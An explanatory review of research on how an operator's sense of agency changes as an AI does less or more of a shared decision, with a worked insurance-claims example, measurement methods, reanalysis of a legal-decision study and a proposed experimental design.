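# How an operator's sense of agency changes when an AI takes a smaller or larger part in a decision

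## What do "participation level" and "sense of agency" mean, and how are they measured?

Sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Psychologists have mostly studied it by having one person press one button. It is harder to define when a machine does part of the work, as AI systems now do in many kinds of decision. An operator is the person who works with such a system on a decision and who acts on the result or supervises the system. How much in control an operator feels depends partly on how much the AI does. Few people have studied whether this feeling changes as much when the AI does less as when it does more.

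For example, a claims assessor at an insurance company might use an AI to help decide whether a household gets money for water damage. At first, the AI only gathers the policy, the photographs and the plumber's invoice, and the assessor does the rest. After an upgrade, it also recommends a decision, such as paying 3,200 euros. After another, it decides the claim and sends the money unless she stops it before the end of the day.

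The AI's participation level is how much of the decision task it carries out, from none to all. The AI steps in when this level rises above a stated starting point and steps back when it falls below that point. If the office starts with the version that recommends, moving to automatic payment is a step in, and returning to evidence-gathering is a step back. A system offers adjustable assistance if the operator, the system itself, or both can change the level during use.

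### What an AI can take over

Some schemes for describing automation rank it in levels. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, summarises one that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. At the first level, the human decides and acts without the system. At the second, the system makes suggestions. At the third, the system decides and the human agrees. At the fourth, the system decides and acts, and the human can only veto. At the fifth, the human does nothing. The last version of the claims system matches the fourth level almost exactly. The version that only gathers evidence doesn't fit any level, because it does some of the work but makes no suggestions.

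Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the task. They named four classes of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can automate all four to different degrees. The claims office then looks like this:

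| Version | Gathering evidence | Analysis | Choice | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers evidence (low) | AI | Assessor | Assessor | Assessor |
| Recommends (middle) | AI | Mostly AI | AI proposes, assessor decides | Assessor |
| Decides unless stopped (high) | AI | AI | AI, with assessor's veto | AI |

The versions can be ordered as low, middle and high because each does everything the previous one did and more. But the two steps between them are not necessarily the same size, or even the same kind of change. The first upgrade hands over analysis and a proposal, while the second hands over the choice and the payment. If the assessor's feeling of control drops more at the second upgrade than at the first, that may be because she cares more about who makes the payment than about who reads the invoice.

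### Feeling in control and being in control

The operator's sense of agency is separate from her actual control, which is how far her own choices determine the outcome. One could test her control by having her choose differently and checking whether different households got paid. The two can differ because people sometimes feel that they did something they did not do, or do something without feeling that the action was theirs.

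In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, which discusses people who work with automated systems, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) divide sense of agency into the senses of intending, starting and controlling an action. When a system makes the decisions, people usually credit it with starting the action, so Pagliari and colleagues concentrate on felt control, which can be an illusion if the person has no objective control. For example, an assessor with 400 automatic payments a day may feel in charge because she could veto any one of them, even if she changes almost none. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), on how people interact with language models, similarly argues that when users delegate work to an AI, keeping the final choice over whether to use the result does not by itself establish control over the action.

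Responsibility is distinct from both participation level and sense of agency. *Sense of agency in joint action* (Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues, 2024) treats sense of agency as a necessary condition of personal liability, though a court can convict someone who felt no agency. For decisions that people make with an automated aid, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) separates the responsibility a model assigns to the person, the responsibility shown in the person's behaviour, and the responsibility the person reports. In its experiments, the responsibility people reported tracked the responsibility the model assigned to them. In one analysis, about half of this effect was mediated by people's measured behaviour, and the other half was direct. Felt responsibility therefore reflects a person's actual contribution only in part.

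Trust is an attitude towards the system. The assessor may trust the AI completely and therefore feel that the decisions are no longer hers. Autonomy in the philosophical sense concerns whether a person acts on goals she endorses as her own. An assessor who thinks the company's payout rules are unjust could feel fully in control of applying them and still lack autonomy.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) observes that work on human-computer interaction often uses "agency" and "control" interchangeably. People who answer the questionnaires mostly do the same. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative AI, ratings of agency and ratings of control correlated at 0.83 over 148 pairs. The two ratings shared about 69% of their variance, so they are closely related, but a result for one does not automatically apply to the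 other.

### Asking people

In an explicit measure, people rate how much control or authorship they felt. After finishing a decision, or a block of decisions, at one participation level, the operator answers a question, such as how much control she felt over the outcome, by marking a point on a scale. The researcher then averages the marks for each level. Ratings work for decisions that take an hour as well as for those that take a second, which is a large advantage with AI-assisted work.

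They also have well-known faults. Their wording varies widely. *The development of a sense of control scale* notes that earlier studies had used very different ratings, and that none had examined how participants prefer to report their experience. Participants may also give the answers they think the experimenter wants, a risk that *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* raises for explicit reports generally. And people attribute good outcomes to themselves more readily than bad ones, as *Self-reflection, sense of agency, and underlying neural correlates* points out. So if an AI's recommendations improve decisions, operators may rate their own control higher simply because the outcomes were good.

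Some questionnaires measure change in the sense of agency directly. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, participants judged whether a feature of the system augmented, preserved or diminished their sense of agency. To answer, each participant has to supply a baseline from memory, and two participants may have different baselines in mind. If participants instead rate their sense of agency at each participation level and the researcher subtracts the ratings, it is at least clear which levels are being compared.

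A scale with several items averages out some of the quirks of any one question. Tapal, Oren and colleagues introduced the best-known one in *The Sense of Agency Scale* (2017). They wrote 36 statements, had 236 students rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and then kept 13, such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "My actions just happen without my intention". The answers to those 13 fell into two groups, a sense of positive agency and a sense of negative agency. These correlated at only −0.39, so feeling in control is evidently not just the absence of feeling out of control. A second sample of 408 people, with two ambiguous items removed, gave −0.38. To get a single total, researchers can reverse the scores on the negative items and add the two parts.

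The Sense of Agency Scale measures a person's general beliefs about her own agency. When Tapal and colleagues retested 91 of the students two months later, scores on the scale's two parts correlated with the earlier scores at 0.78 and 0.74. That stability is desirable in a measure of a lasting trait, but a drawback in a measure that should change when an AI takes over a task. The scale can show a researcher which operators start out with a strong belief in their own control, but an instrument like the Sense of Agency Rating Scale is better suited to measuring the effect of one episode. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues on Embodiment, Agency* describes it as having ten items about a specific experience that has just ended, with separate scores for involuntariness and effortlessness. Polito and colleagues built it for hypnosis. Researchers would need to use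 the effortlessness items carefully with an AI, since help with a task can make it feel easy without making it feel like one's own.

### Timing a keypress

People tend to perceive the interval between their own action and its effect as shorter than an equal interval between two events they merely observe. This effect is called temporal binding, and researchers often use its size as an implicit measure of agency because they can do so without mentioning agency to participants.

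Vogel, Jording and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, used interval estimation, currently the easiest version to follow. In the active block the participant pressed the space bar whenever she liked. After 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds a dot flashed or a beep sounded. She then marked on a line from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds how long the gap had seemed. In the passive block everything was the same except that a tone, and no keypress, opened the interval. Each block had 60 trials. Binding is the difference between the two averages:

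B = (mean estimate in the passive block) − (mean estimate in the active block)

If someone judges a 450-millisecond gap to last 430 milliseconds when she observes it and 370 when she causes it, her binding is the 60-millisecond difference between the two judgments, not the 80 milliseconds by which she underestimated the gap she caused. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) insist on this distinction in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, because people misjudge short intervals in many conditions and some studies have reported the raw error as if it were binding.

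An older version uses a clock. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, describes participants who watch a clock hand that goes round every 2,560 milliseconds and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. Researchers collect these reports when the keypress and tone each occur alone, and again when the keypress causes the tone. If there is binding, the keypress seems later and the tone seems earlier in the second set of reports.

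Researchers disagree about what binding measures. According to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, two early results suggested that it is a sign of agency. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the participant's finger move, the perceived interval grew instead of shrinking. The shortening also vanished when experimenters led people to believe that the two events had no causal connection. The second result fits at least as well with the rival view that binding reflects perceived causation, regardless of who causes the event.

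Later work has strengthened that rival explanation. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, pointed out that binding also occurs for actions people only watch, and at intervals of more than a second, which are too long for the brain's short-range motor predictions to explain. Kong and colleagues had participants in virtual reality switch on a light bulb, either by pressing a button or by having the experimenter push their finger down on it. Both kinds of press produced binding compared with a bulb that lit without a press, and the amount of binding did not differ between them. The Bayes factors for a difference were 0.11 for a near bulb and 0.27 for a far one, and values below a third count as substantial evidence of no difference. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* reports another virtual-reality experiment,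 in which passive presses shortened the perceived interval more than active ones did at intervals of 400 and 600 milliseconds.

There is evidence on the other side. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* found binding when an experimenter caused the effect, but more of it when the participants did so themselves; the odds of a higher estimate were 1.26 times as great when the experimenter acted. The fairest reading is probably that perceived causation does most of the work and one's own action sometimes adds a little. Nor does it help to call binding an implicit measure and conclude that it measures an implicit agency. As Kong and colleagues point out, "implicit" describes how the researcher asks, which leaves open what the answer is about. (In Vogel and colleagues' study, binding did not correlate with scores on the Sense of Agency Scale.)

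All this evidence comes from keypresses, and binding is harder to use for AI-assisted decisions. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) recommend binding for interactions that take less than a second and warn that it may not suit much longer ones. A claim takes minutes to assess. A researcher could still measure binding between the assessor's click on "approve" and the confirmation on her screen, but that would reflect her sense of agency over the click more than over the judgement behind it. In the last version of the system, she usually does not click at all, so there is no action to start the interval. Comparisons between participation levels therefore have to rely mostly on ratings.

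### Gain, loss and two kinds of study

Let A(p) be an operator's sense of agency at participation level p, on whichever measure the researcher has chosen. The gain from stepping back and the loss from stepping in, both from the middle level, are

G = A(low) − A(middle)

L = A(middle) − A(high)

Both are positive if agency falls as the AI does more. A negative value is possible too, for instance if an aid makes a hopeless task manageable and people feel more in control with it. The effect is asymmetric when G and L differ. Suppose the assessor rates her control at 8 out of 10 when the AI gathers evidence, 7 when it recommends and 4 when it decides unless stopped. Then G is 1 and L is 3. Subtracting one from the other gives

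L − G = 2A(middle) − A(low) − A(high)

which is zero exactly when the middle rating lies halfway between the outer two. Here halfway would be 6, and she gave 7.

An asymmetry can arise simply because the two steps in participation are unequal, as they are in the claims office. It can also arise because the rating scale has a maximum. Someone who already gives 9 at the middle level can go up by only one point but has plenty of room to go down.

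To show that the loss and the gain differ, a researcher has to test L − G directly. It isn't enough that the loss is significant and the gain is not. Kong and colleagues make the same criticism of studies of binding at near and far distances, where one widely discussed difference was about 11 milliseconds on a computer screen and about 1 millisecond on a real table, and the original researchers had not tested it directly. The direct test also needs more data. If the three averages are equally noisy and equally correlated, the standard error of L − G is √3, or about 1.7, times that of G alone. With binding, each A is itself a difference, so every participation level needs its own passive baseline.

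How the three values of A came about also matters. A fixed-level comparison holds people, or blocks of trials, at constant participation levels and compares them. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) is an example with real AI assistance. People replied to emails without AI, with an AI that they prompted, and with an AI that asked them questions and worked from the answers. They reported the least agency and control with the AI that asked questions. Agreement between participants was very high (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.95 for agency and 0.89 for control), although the test statistics imply that there were only twelve participants. The result describes how it feels to work in each condition, but not how someone would feel on the day her employer took the question-asking AI away after months of use.

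A switching comparison addresses that by measuring the same operator before and after the level changes. The two designs agree only if there is no path dependence, meaning that agency at one level doesn't depend on the level that came before it. Suppose assessors who have always worked at one level give ratings of 8, 6 and 4, so that G and L are both 2. Assessors who start at the middle level and then switch might give 7 after the AI steps back and 3 after it steps in, which makes G equal to 1 and L equal to 3. The fixed-level study would show equal steps and the switching study a threefold difference, and both results would be correct because the studies measure different things. The reverse can also happen, so unequal steps in a fixed-level comparison don't show how anyone reacts to a change.

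Switching studies always take the "after" measurement second, so practice can affect the result. Fixed-level studies can largely avoid this problem by varying the order of conditions. If practice alone changes a measure by d between the two measurements, a switching study will find a gain of G + d instead of G and a loss of L − d instead of L. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* found that binding weakened as people learned, in work that did not involve AI assistance. With binding, then, d is negative, so practice would make the gain look smaller and the loss look larger, creating an apparent asymmetry even if the true gain and loss were equal. With ratings, d could well be positive, because people tend to report more agency as they perform better. Researchers can estimate d from a group of operators who stay at the middle level for the same length of time, then correct both figures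 for it.

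## What has been found when an AI steps back and when it steps in?

No known published experiment directly compares how people's sense of agency changes when an AI steps back from a shared decision and when it steps in. Until one does, there is no good reason to assume that either change has the larger effect.

Many related experiments compare fixed participation levels, and one of them, about a legal decision, has the three levels that G and L require. In an older experiment, people learned a physical task alone or with a partner and then switched. The results differed depending on the direction of the switch, but the partner was human.

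### Comparisons of fixed levels

In most comparisons of fixed automation levels, people feel less agency when the machine does more. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, ran three experiments in which people rated their sense of agency. At higher levels of automation, people reported less agency and took less risk, and the lower agency ratings statistically accounted for the entire link between automation and risk-taking.

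Temporal binding has given the same result in at least one experiment. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a 2012 flight-simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, in which participants had to steer an aircraft out of a conflict. They chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it, and the researchers automated this sequence to four degrees. Participants then estimated the time between the button press and a message reporting whether the manoeuvre had succeeded. Their estimates grew gradually with the degree of automation, which means binding weakened. The same review reports a driving-simulator study in which the system corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Even this limited help lowered drivers' agency ratings compared with manual driving.

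These results make it likely that G and L are both positive, at least when the help doesn't make people much better at the task. They provide little evidence about which is larger, because a gradual decline over four levels can still be steeper at one end, and the levels may not be evenly spaced.

Studies of AI-assisted decisions often have too few levels of AI participation to compare one change in agency with another. *Aligning Minds and Machines* uses both ratings and temporal binding in a simulated autonomous-driving task, but it compares only two degrees of automation, which gives a single difference. Jalbert's *The Neural Basis of Control*, a student project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has four conditions: no AI, AI help with sampling, AI help with placing, and AI for the whole task. In preliminary data from 12 participants, agency was lowest when the AI did everything,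 with a mean of 2.21. But the AI helps with different stages of the task in the two intermediate conditions, so neither is clearly a higher level of participation, and G and L have no definite values without an agreed middle level.

### A legal decision with three levels of AI

Liu and Li (2026) come closer to what is needed in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*. They had 300 adults read a short fictional account of a legal recommendation that a human reviewer had made with an AI. The account had three versions, and a different 100 adults read each one.

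In the low-involvement version, the AI searched for documents and organised the information, while the reviewer assessed the evidence and wrote the recommendation. In the moderate version, the AI made a recommendation and gave its reasons, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation. In the high version, the AI did most of the substantive analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. The low and moderate versions correspond quite well to the first two versions of the insurance company's claims system. The high version differs from the third because the recommendation still takes effect only if the reviewer confirms it.

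All the participants then learned that the process had given too little weight to mitigating information and that the outcome was inappropriate. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the AI's involvement, the reviewer's control over the decision, the reviewer's responsibility, and how far the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own, which Liu and Li call psychological ownership.

The participants rated a fictional person's control. They did not review cases, use an AI or report how much control they felt themselves. Their ratings therefore bear on an operator's own sense of agency only if people judge themselves roughly as they judge a character in a story.

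With that reservation, the averages give values for G and L. The last two columns of this table show each difference divided by the corresponding difference in perceived AI involvement.

| Rating | Low | Moderate | High | G (low to moderate) | L (moderate to high) | G per point of involvement | L per point of involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | 2.74 | 4.73 | 6.17 | 1.99 (rise) | 1.44 (rise) | – | – |
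| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 | 1.13 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Reviewer's ownership | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 | 1.12 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

On the raw figures, G is larger than L for all three judgements of the reviewer. For control, L − G is −0.51. Based on the published standard deviations and group sizes, its standard error is about 0.18 and its 95% confidence interval is about −0.86 to −0.16, so chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry. For ownership, L − G is −0.14, with an interval of about −0.47 to 0.19, which is compatible with L and G being equal.

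Liu and Li ran the equivalent test on responsibility, using a quadratic contrast. They report a coefficient of 0.092 (p = 0.012), which is one-sixth of the difference between G and L. They take this to suggest that the human's responsibility falls more steeply between low and moderate AI involvement than between moderate and high. Responsibility assigned to the AI, by contrast, rose less at the first step (1.23) than at the second (1.54). Participants evidently didn't treat responsibility as a fixed total in which the AI gains whatever the human loses.

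Participants, however, saw a bigger jump in AI involvement from low to moderate (1.99 points) than from moderate to high (1.44), which could by itself make G larger than L. Dividing G and L by the size of their steps is a rough way to allow for this. For control, the gap between them then shrinks, from 1.13 against 0.62 to 0.57 against 0.43. For ownership, the order reverses, and the step from moderate to high lowers ownership more per point of involvement than the step from low to moderate.

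The asymmetry in control would vanish if the first step were about 1.8 times the size of the second (1.13 / 0.62). For ownership, the ratio would need to be about 1.2 (0.96 / 0.82). The measured ratio is about 1.4 (1.99 / 1.44), which falls between the two, so the asymmetries in control and ownership run in opposite directions. If a different but equally reasonable measure of AI involvement gave a ratio of 1.9 or 1.1, they would run in the same direction.

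The involvement scale also isn't a very good measure of the size of each step. The high version averaged 6.17 out of 7, close to the top of the scale, and its ratings were less spread out than those of the other two groups (a standard deviation of 0.45, against 0.58 and 0.54). Both are what one would expect if some participants wanted to give a higher rating and couldn't. In that case the second step was bigger than 1.44, and the table overstates the loss per unit. The rescaled differences are also small compared with the noise. Even if one treats the step sizes as known exactly, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates includes zero for control (about −0.35 to 0.08) and for ownership (about −0.11 to 0.28). So the reversal in ownership shouldn't be taken as a finding about ownership. The arithmetic does show that the sign of an asymmetry can depend on how one measures the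 distance between participation levels.

Another problem, which rescaling can't fix, is that the three versions differ at once in what the AI can do, how much authority the reviewer has and what chances he has to intervene. The items about control asked whether the reviewer could influence, inspect, correct or override the decision, and the stories more or less told participants the answers. Liu and Li acknowledge that the ratings may partly show only that participants had understood the story, or had given the answers it seemed to call for. Ratings of control and ownership also correlated at 0.81, so they are hardly independent evidence.

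Even so, participants rated the reviewer's control in the moderate version surprisingly low, at 3.94, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. He could look at all the evidence and reject the AI's proposal, which is most of what the control items ask about. Reducing his role to procedural checks lowered the rating by only another 0.62. The bad outcome may explain this, because a reviewer who had every opportunity to catch a mistake and missed it may seem less in control than his formal powers suggest. If so, the low rating at the moderate level, and much of the asymmetry, might disappear in a story that ended well. Liu and Li used only the adverse outcome, so their data can't show whether this is right.

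The sample also limits the result. The participants were 18 to 35 years old, lived in one city and had no expertise in legal decisions. The researchers also dropped 18 of 318 candidate records and could no longer determine which versions, if any, those people had read.

The study's most important limitation for this question is that no participant experienced a change in the AI's role. The figure of 1.13 is the difference between people who read the low version and other people who read the moderate one, so it could equally be called the gain when an AI steps back from moderate to low or the loss when it steps in from low to moderate. The asymmetry in the table shows only where on the scale the larger difference lies.

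### When a partner joins or leaves

The best evidence about the direction of change comes from research on joint action, in which two people do a task together. In *The sense of agency during skill learning in individuals and dyads*, Van der Wel, Sebanz and Knoblich (2012) had people learn, either alone or in pairs, a task that required coordinating forces by touch. Some then switched to the other arrangement.

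In a closely related experiment, *Let the Force Be With Us*, participants moved a pendulum-like pole back and forth between two targets by pulling on cords attached to either side of its base. A person working alone held both cords, while people in pairs held one each and had to feel through the pole what their partner was doing.

According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, the 2012 experiment found no change in sense of agency when people who had learned the task alone moved to joint control. Sense of agency rose greatly when people who had learned it with a partner went on alone. Performance did not differ significantly between individual and joint control. Van der Wel and colleagues call the rise an "illusory boost" and conclude that agency depended on the context in which people first learned the task.

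The sense of agency rose a lot when the partner left and barely fell when the partner joined. If the partner stands in for an AI, the first case corresponds to the AI stepping back and the second to the AI stepping in. Unlike the legal study, this comparison has only two levels. Different people moved between them in opposite directions, so the step was the same size both ways and unequal steps can't explain the result. If agency depended only on the current level, the rise would have to equal the fall.

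Practice is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose people rate their agency one point higher when working alone than when working together, and practice adds one point to whichever condition they rate second. People who switch from solo to joint work would lose one point from the switch and gain one from practice, so their ratings would stay the same, while people who switch from joint to solo work would gain two points. This would produce the published pattern of a large rise in one direction and no change in the other, even though the switch itself has an equally large effect in both directions.

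Practice may explain some of the jump in agency after the partner left, since agency increased with better performance in all the groups. But there is reason to doubt that it explains the whole jump, because agency rose only minimally in pairs during the initial learning. It would be odd for more of the same practice to produce a big increase as soon as people were alone. Still, people may have learned a good deal in the pair and been unable to credit themselves with it until the partner had gone.

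Another result also suggests that the effect of history is real. When people worked alone, their sense of control was correlated with how accurately they performed. In pairs there was no significant correlation, except among those who had previously worked alone. These people seem to have kept judging the joint task by the standard they had learned on their own. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* similarly proposes that whichever arrangement came first serves as the baseline. On this account, people who begin with joint control notice the increase when they get sole control. People who begin alone judge the joint task mostly by how well it goes, and here it went about as well as before, so they noticed no loss of control.

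It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Pulling a cord takes seconds and gives constant feedback through the hands, while an assessor may not learn that a decision was wrong until weeks later, if ever. The partner in the 2012 experiment was also human and left completely, but an AI that steps back often stays on the screen. *Working with an online artificial partner* reports that people who worked with an artificial partner gave lower explicit ratings of agency, and attributes this to the partner's implied ability to act rather than its mere presence. If that also holds for decisions, an assessor whose AI has gone back to gathering evidence, but could resume making recommendations at any time, might regain less sense of agency than someone whose partner has left the room. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it with an AI whose participation falls.

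At Level 3 of the standard scale of driving automation, the car does all of the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) is a simulator study with 33 participants on how these transfers of control affect drivers' sense of agency. It also covers how dangerous the situation seemed, how much drivers trusted the car and whether they agreed with its decisions about handing over.

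Those additional measures matter because the two transitions differ in more than direction. A driver typically lets the car take over on an easy stretch of road and gets control back when the car meets something it can't deal with. If she feels little gain in agency at that moment, it may be because she is alarmed or thinks the car chose a bad time. Level 3 transitions are also very large, because the car goes from doing none of the driving to doing all of it, or the reverse. Adding recommendations to an office's document search is a much smaller change, so a Level 3 result would apply most naturally to decision systems in which a person and an AI hand whole cases back and forth.

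### What a decisive experiment would need

The weaknesses of these studies suggest how to design a better one. Researchers could vary how many judgements the AI makes on each claim at the insurance company. Each claim would require ten, such as whether the damage was sudden, whether the policy covers the pipe and whether the plumber's invoice is plausible. The AI would make two of them at the low level, five at the middle level and eight at the high level. The assessor would make the rest and sign off on the claim at every level.

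This makes the two steps equal in the number of judgements and, more importantly, alike in kind, because the AI never moves from advising to deciding or from deciding to paying. The researchers should also check that the steps seem equal to the people involved. They could ask a separate group of assessors to rate the AI's involvement at each level, then adjust the middle level until it lies halfway between the others. They should choose the judgements carefully too, because three trivial questions about the invoice are a smaller step than three questions about liability.

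To separate the effect of a change from the effect of practice, some assessors have to stay where they are. Three groups start at the middle level and rate their agency after a few weeks. Then one group moves to the low level, one moves to the high level and one carries on as before, and everybody rates again. Suppose these are the results on a ten-point scale:

| Group | First rating | Second rating | Change |
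|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, then low | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Middle, then high | 6.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Middle throughout | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

Without the third group, the gain and the loss would both appear to be 1.5 points. That group shows that practice adds half a point to everybody's second rating, so the gain is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the loss is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

If Δ stands for each group's change, the quantity to test is

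L − G = 2Δ(middle throughout) − Δ(middle, then low) − Δ(middle, then high)

The average for the group whose AI involvement stays the same is counted twice in the comparison, so an error in it has twice the effect on the result. If changes vary equally within all three groups, the most efficient design makes this group twice as large as each of the others. Researchers who treat it as only a control and make it smaller than the others would lose precision.

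The design also needs both orders, with some assessors moving away from the middle level and others moving toward it. The three groups above show whether moving down from the middle has a different effect from moving up, but that difference could come from path dependence or from the shape of the curve. Two more groups can separate these explanations, one moving from the low level to the middle and the other from the high level to the middle. At the end, three sets of assessors with the same amount of practice are all working at the middle level, and they differ only in their earlier level. If the earlier level doesn't matter, they should give the same ratings. If those who came down from the high level rate their agency above those who came up from the low level, the earlier level is serving as a baseline, as the joint-action results would suggest. The reverse is also possible, for instance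 if assessors lose confidence under a highly active AI and don't recover it straight away.

Matching performance across conditions is probably the hardest requirement to meet. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which participants used two keys to move a dot into a square as fast as they could. In one condition the dot responded to every keypress, and in the other the computer prevented it from moving away from the square. Participants did better with this help and reported a stronger sense of agency, even though the computer overrode some of their keypresses. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, the keys responded with a delay, which made the game very difficult, and another group later found the same effect in people who knew about the help.

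Chen and Zhang found that operators had a lower sense of agency when the level of automation was higher, but a higher sense of agency when the automation was more reliable. If a company installs a more reliable AI and also gives it more to do, the two effects may cancel out.

Better performance distorts the gain and the loss equally only if each step towards more AI involvement improves performance by the same amount. If better results add half a point to agency at each step, the observed gain and loss are both half a point too small, and L − G is still correct. But accuracy often levels off. If going from two AI judgements to five prevents most of the errors, and going from five to eight prevents hardly any, only the gain comes out too small. The loss then looks larger by comparison, for a reason unrelated to direction. The researchers could avoid this by picking claims on which the assessors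 and the AI are about equally accurate, so that the error rate stays the same at all three levels. Liu and Li kept the outcome constant by giving every reader the same bad ending. That is a start, but a real test would need a realistic mixture of good and bad outcomes.

It also matters who decides on the change. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), participants could adjust the robot's share of control at any point during the task. This is a good way to learn what people prefer, but a poor way to compare stepping back with stepping in, because people who reduce the robot's help exercise control by doing so and may already have been confident. Experimenters should therefore assign assessors to groups and, in a first experiment, decide on the change themselves.

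Researchers need to choose the measure in advance. With the online artificial partner, explicit ratings of agency fell while the implicit measure rose, so a researcher who collected both and reported whichever showed an asymmetry could find one in either direction. Ratings are the practical choice for claims that take minutes to assess. However, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* points out that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently even when their sense of agency is much the same. Assessors whose AI visibly changes will probably report some change in agency for that reason alone. This would inflate both the gain and the loss, but it would distort the difference between them less, provided that the first ratings are near the middle of the scale, with equal room to rise and fall.

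Finally, the experiment has to be large. If control ratings vary as much as they did in the legal study, 100 people at each of three fixed levels would give roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a half-point difference between G and L on the seven-point scale. Detecting a quarter-point difference would take about 400 at each level. Switching studies need fewer people if first and second ratings are strongly correlated, because comparing each person with herself then removes more noise than it adds. At a correlation of 0.5, it adds as much as it removes, so the advantage disappears. Twelve participants, or even 33, would be enough to detect an asymmetry only if it were very large.

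## Could the asymmetry come from where the AI starts?

If agency falls faster over one part of the range of AI participation than over another, an operator who starts between the two will gain a different amount of agency when the AI does less than she loses when it does more. In the legal study, readers thought that the reviewer lost more control between low and moderate AI involvement than between moderate and high. This alone makes G larger than L at the moderate level, even if people react to gains and losses in the same way.

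### How a bend in the curve produces an asymmetry

Suppose that agency depends only on the AI's current participation level, and that the low, middle and high levels are equally far apart. If agency falls in a straight line as participation rises, the middle value is the average of the outer two, so G − L = A(low) + A(high) − 2A(middle) = 0. If agency drops steeply at first and then levels off (a convex curve), the middle value is below that average and the gain is larger than the loss. If agency drops gently at first and then steeply (a concave curve), the middle value is above the average and the loss is larger.

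A curve can also bend one way and then the other. Suppose an assessor rates her agency at 9, 8.5, 6, 3.5 and 3 when the AI makes none, two, four, six and eight of the ten judgements on a claim. If the AI starts with two judgements, her rating rises by 0.5 when it makes two fewer and falls by 2.5 when it makes two more. If it starts with four, the same changes raise or lower her rating by 2.5. If it starts with six, they raise it by 2.5 or lower it by 0.5. A researcher who tested only a start of two might conclude that she minds losing control more than she enjoys gaining it, while one who tested only a start of six might conclude the reverse.

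When the steps are unequal, their sizes matter too. Let the AI step back by a or step in by b. For a smooth curve and fairly small steps,

G − L ≈ s(a − b) + c(a² + b²)/2

Here s is how fast agency falls at the starting level, and c is the curvature there (the second derivative, positive if the curve is convex). Halving both steps halves the first term but quarters the second, so when the adjustments are small, a mismatch between the steps can easily hide the effect of curvature.

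### When the machine takes over whole stages

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, measured the sense of agency at four levels of automation in a flight simulator. The participants were 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory with no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. As automation increased, the computer took over choosing the heading, then also setting it, and finally also pressing the button. Each person did nine trials at every level, with the levels in random order. They estimated the interval on each trial and, at the end of each block, rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

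Ratings fell and interval estimates grew at every step, and all the differences between levels were significant at the 1% level. Within each person, the two measures had an average correlation of −0.84 across the four levels. This is good evidence about the order of the levels, but it shows much less about the shape of the curve. A bend in the curve hardly changes a correlation over four points. Ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would correlate at −0.92 with estimates of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.0 seconds, even though the ratings fall in equal steps and the last step in the estimates is seven times the first. Also, people who notice four levels and have a scale with four whole numbers may simply give each level its own number.

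*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) avoided that problem by giving each of its 180 participants only one level. Some pressed a key whenever they liked, some pressed it after a warning from the computer, and for the rest the computer acted by itself. A tone followed, and participants reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice. On average, their reproductions were 28.7 milliseconds too short when they decided for themselves, 30.9 too long after a warning and 83.8 too long when the computer acted. Longer reproductions mean weaker binding, so on this measure G is about 60 milliseconds and L about 53. The change across the three levels is therefore close to a straight line, and the difference of 7 milliseconds is too small to interpret because individual reproductions varied so much (standard deviations of around 400 milliseconds).

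However, the straight line may be an average of two bent ones. Participants had to remember either two or eight letters. The number of letters made no significant difference at the outer levels, but after a warning the error was 1.8 milliseconds with two letters and 60.6 with eight. If the outer levels keep their overall averages, the figures are as follows:

| Memory load | Own decision (ms) | After a warning (ms) | Computer acts (ms) | G (ms) | L (ms) |
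|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters | −28.7 | 1.8 | 83.8 | 30.5 | 82.0 |
| Eight letters | −28.7 | 60.6 | 83.8 | 89.2 | 23.2 |

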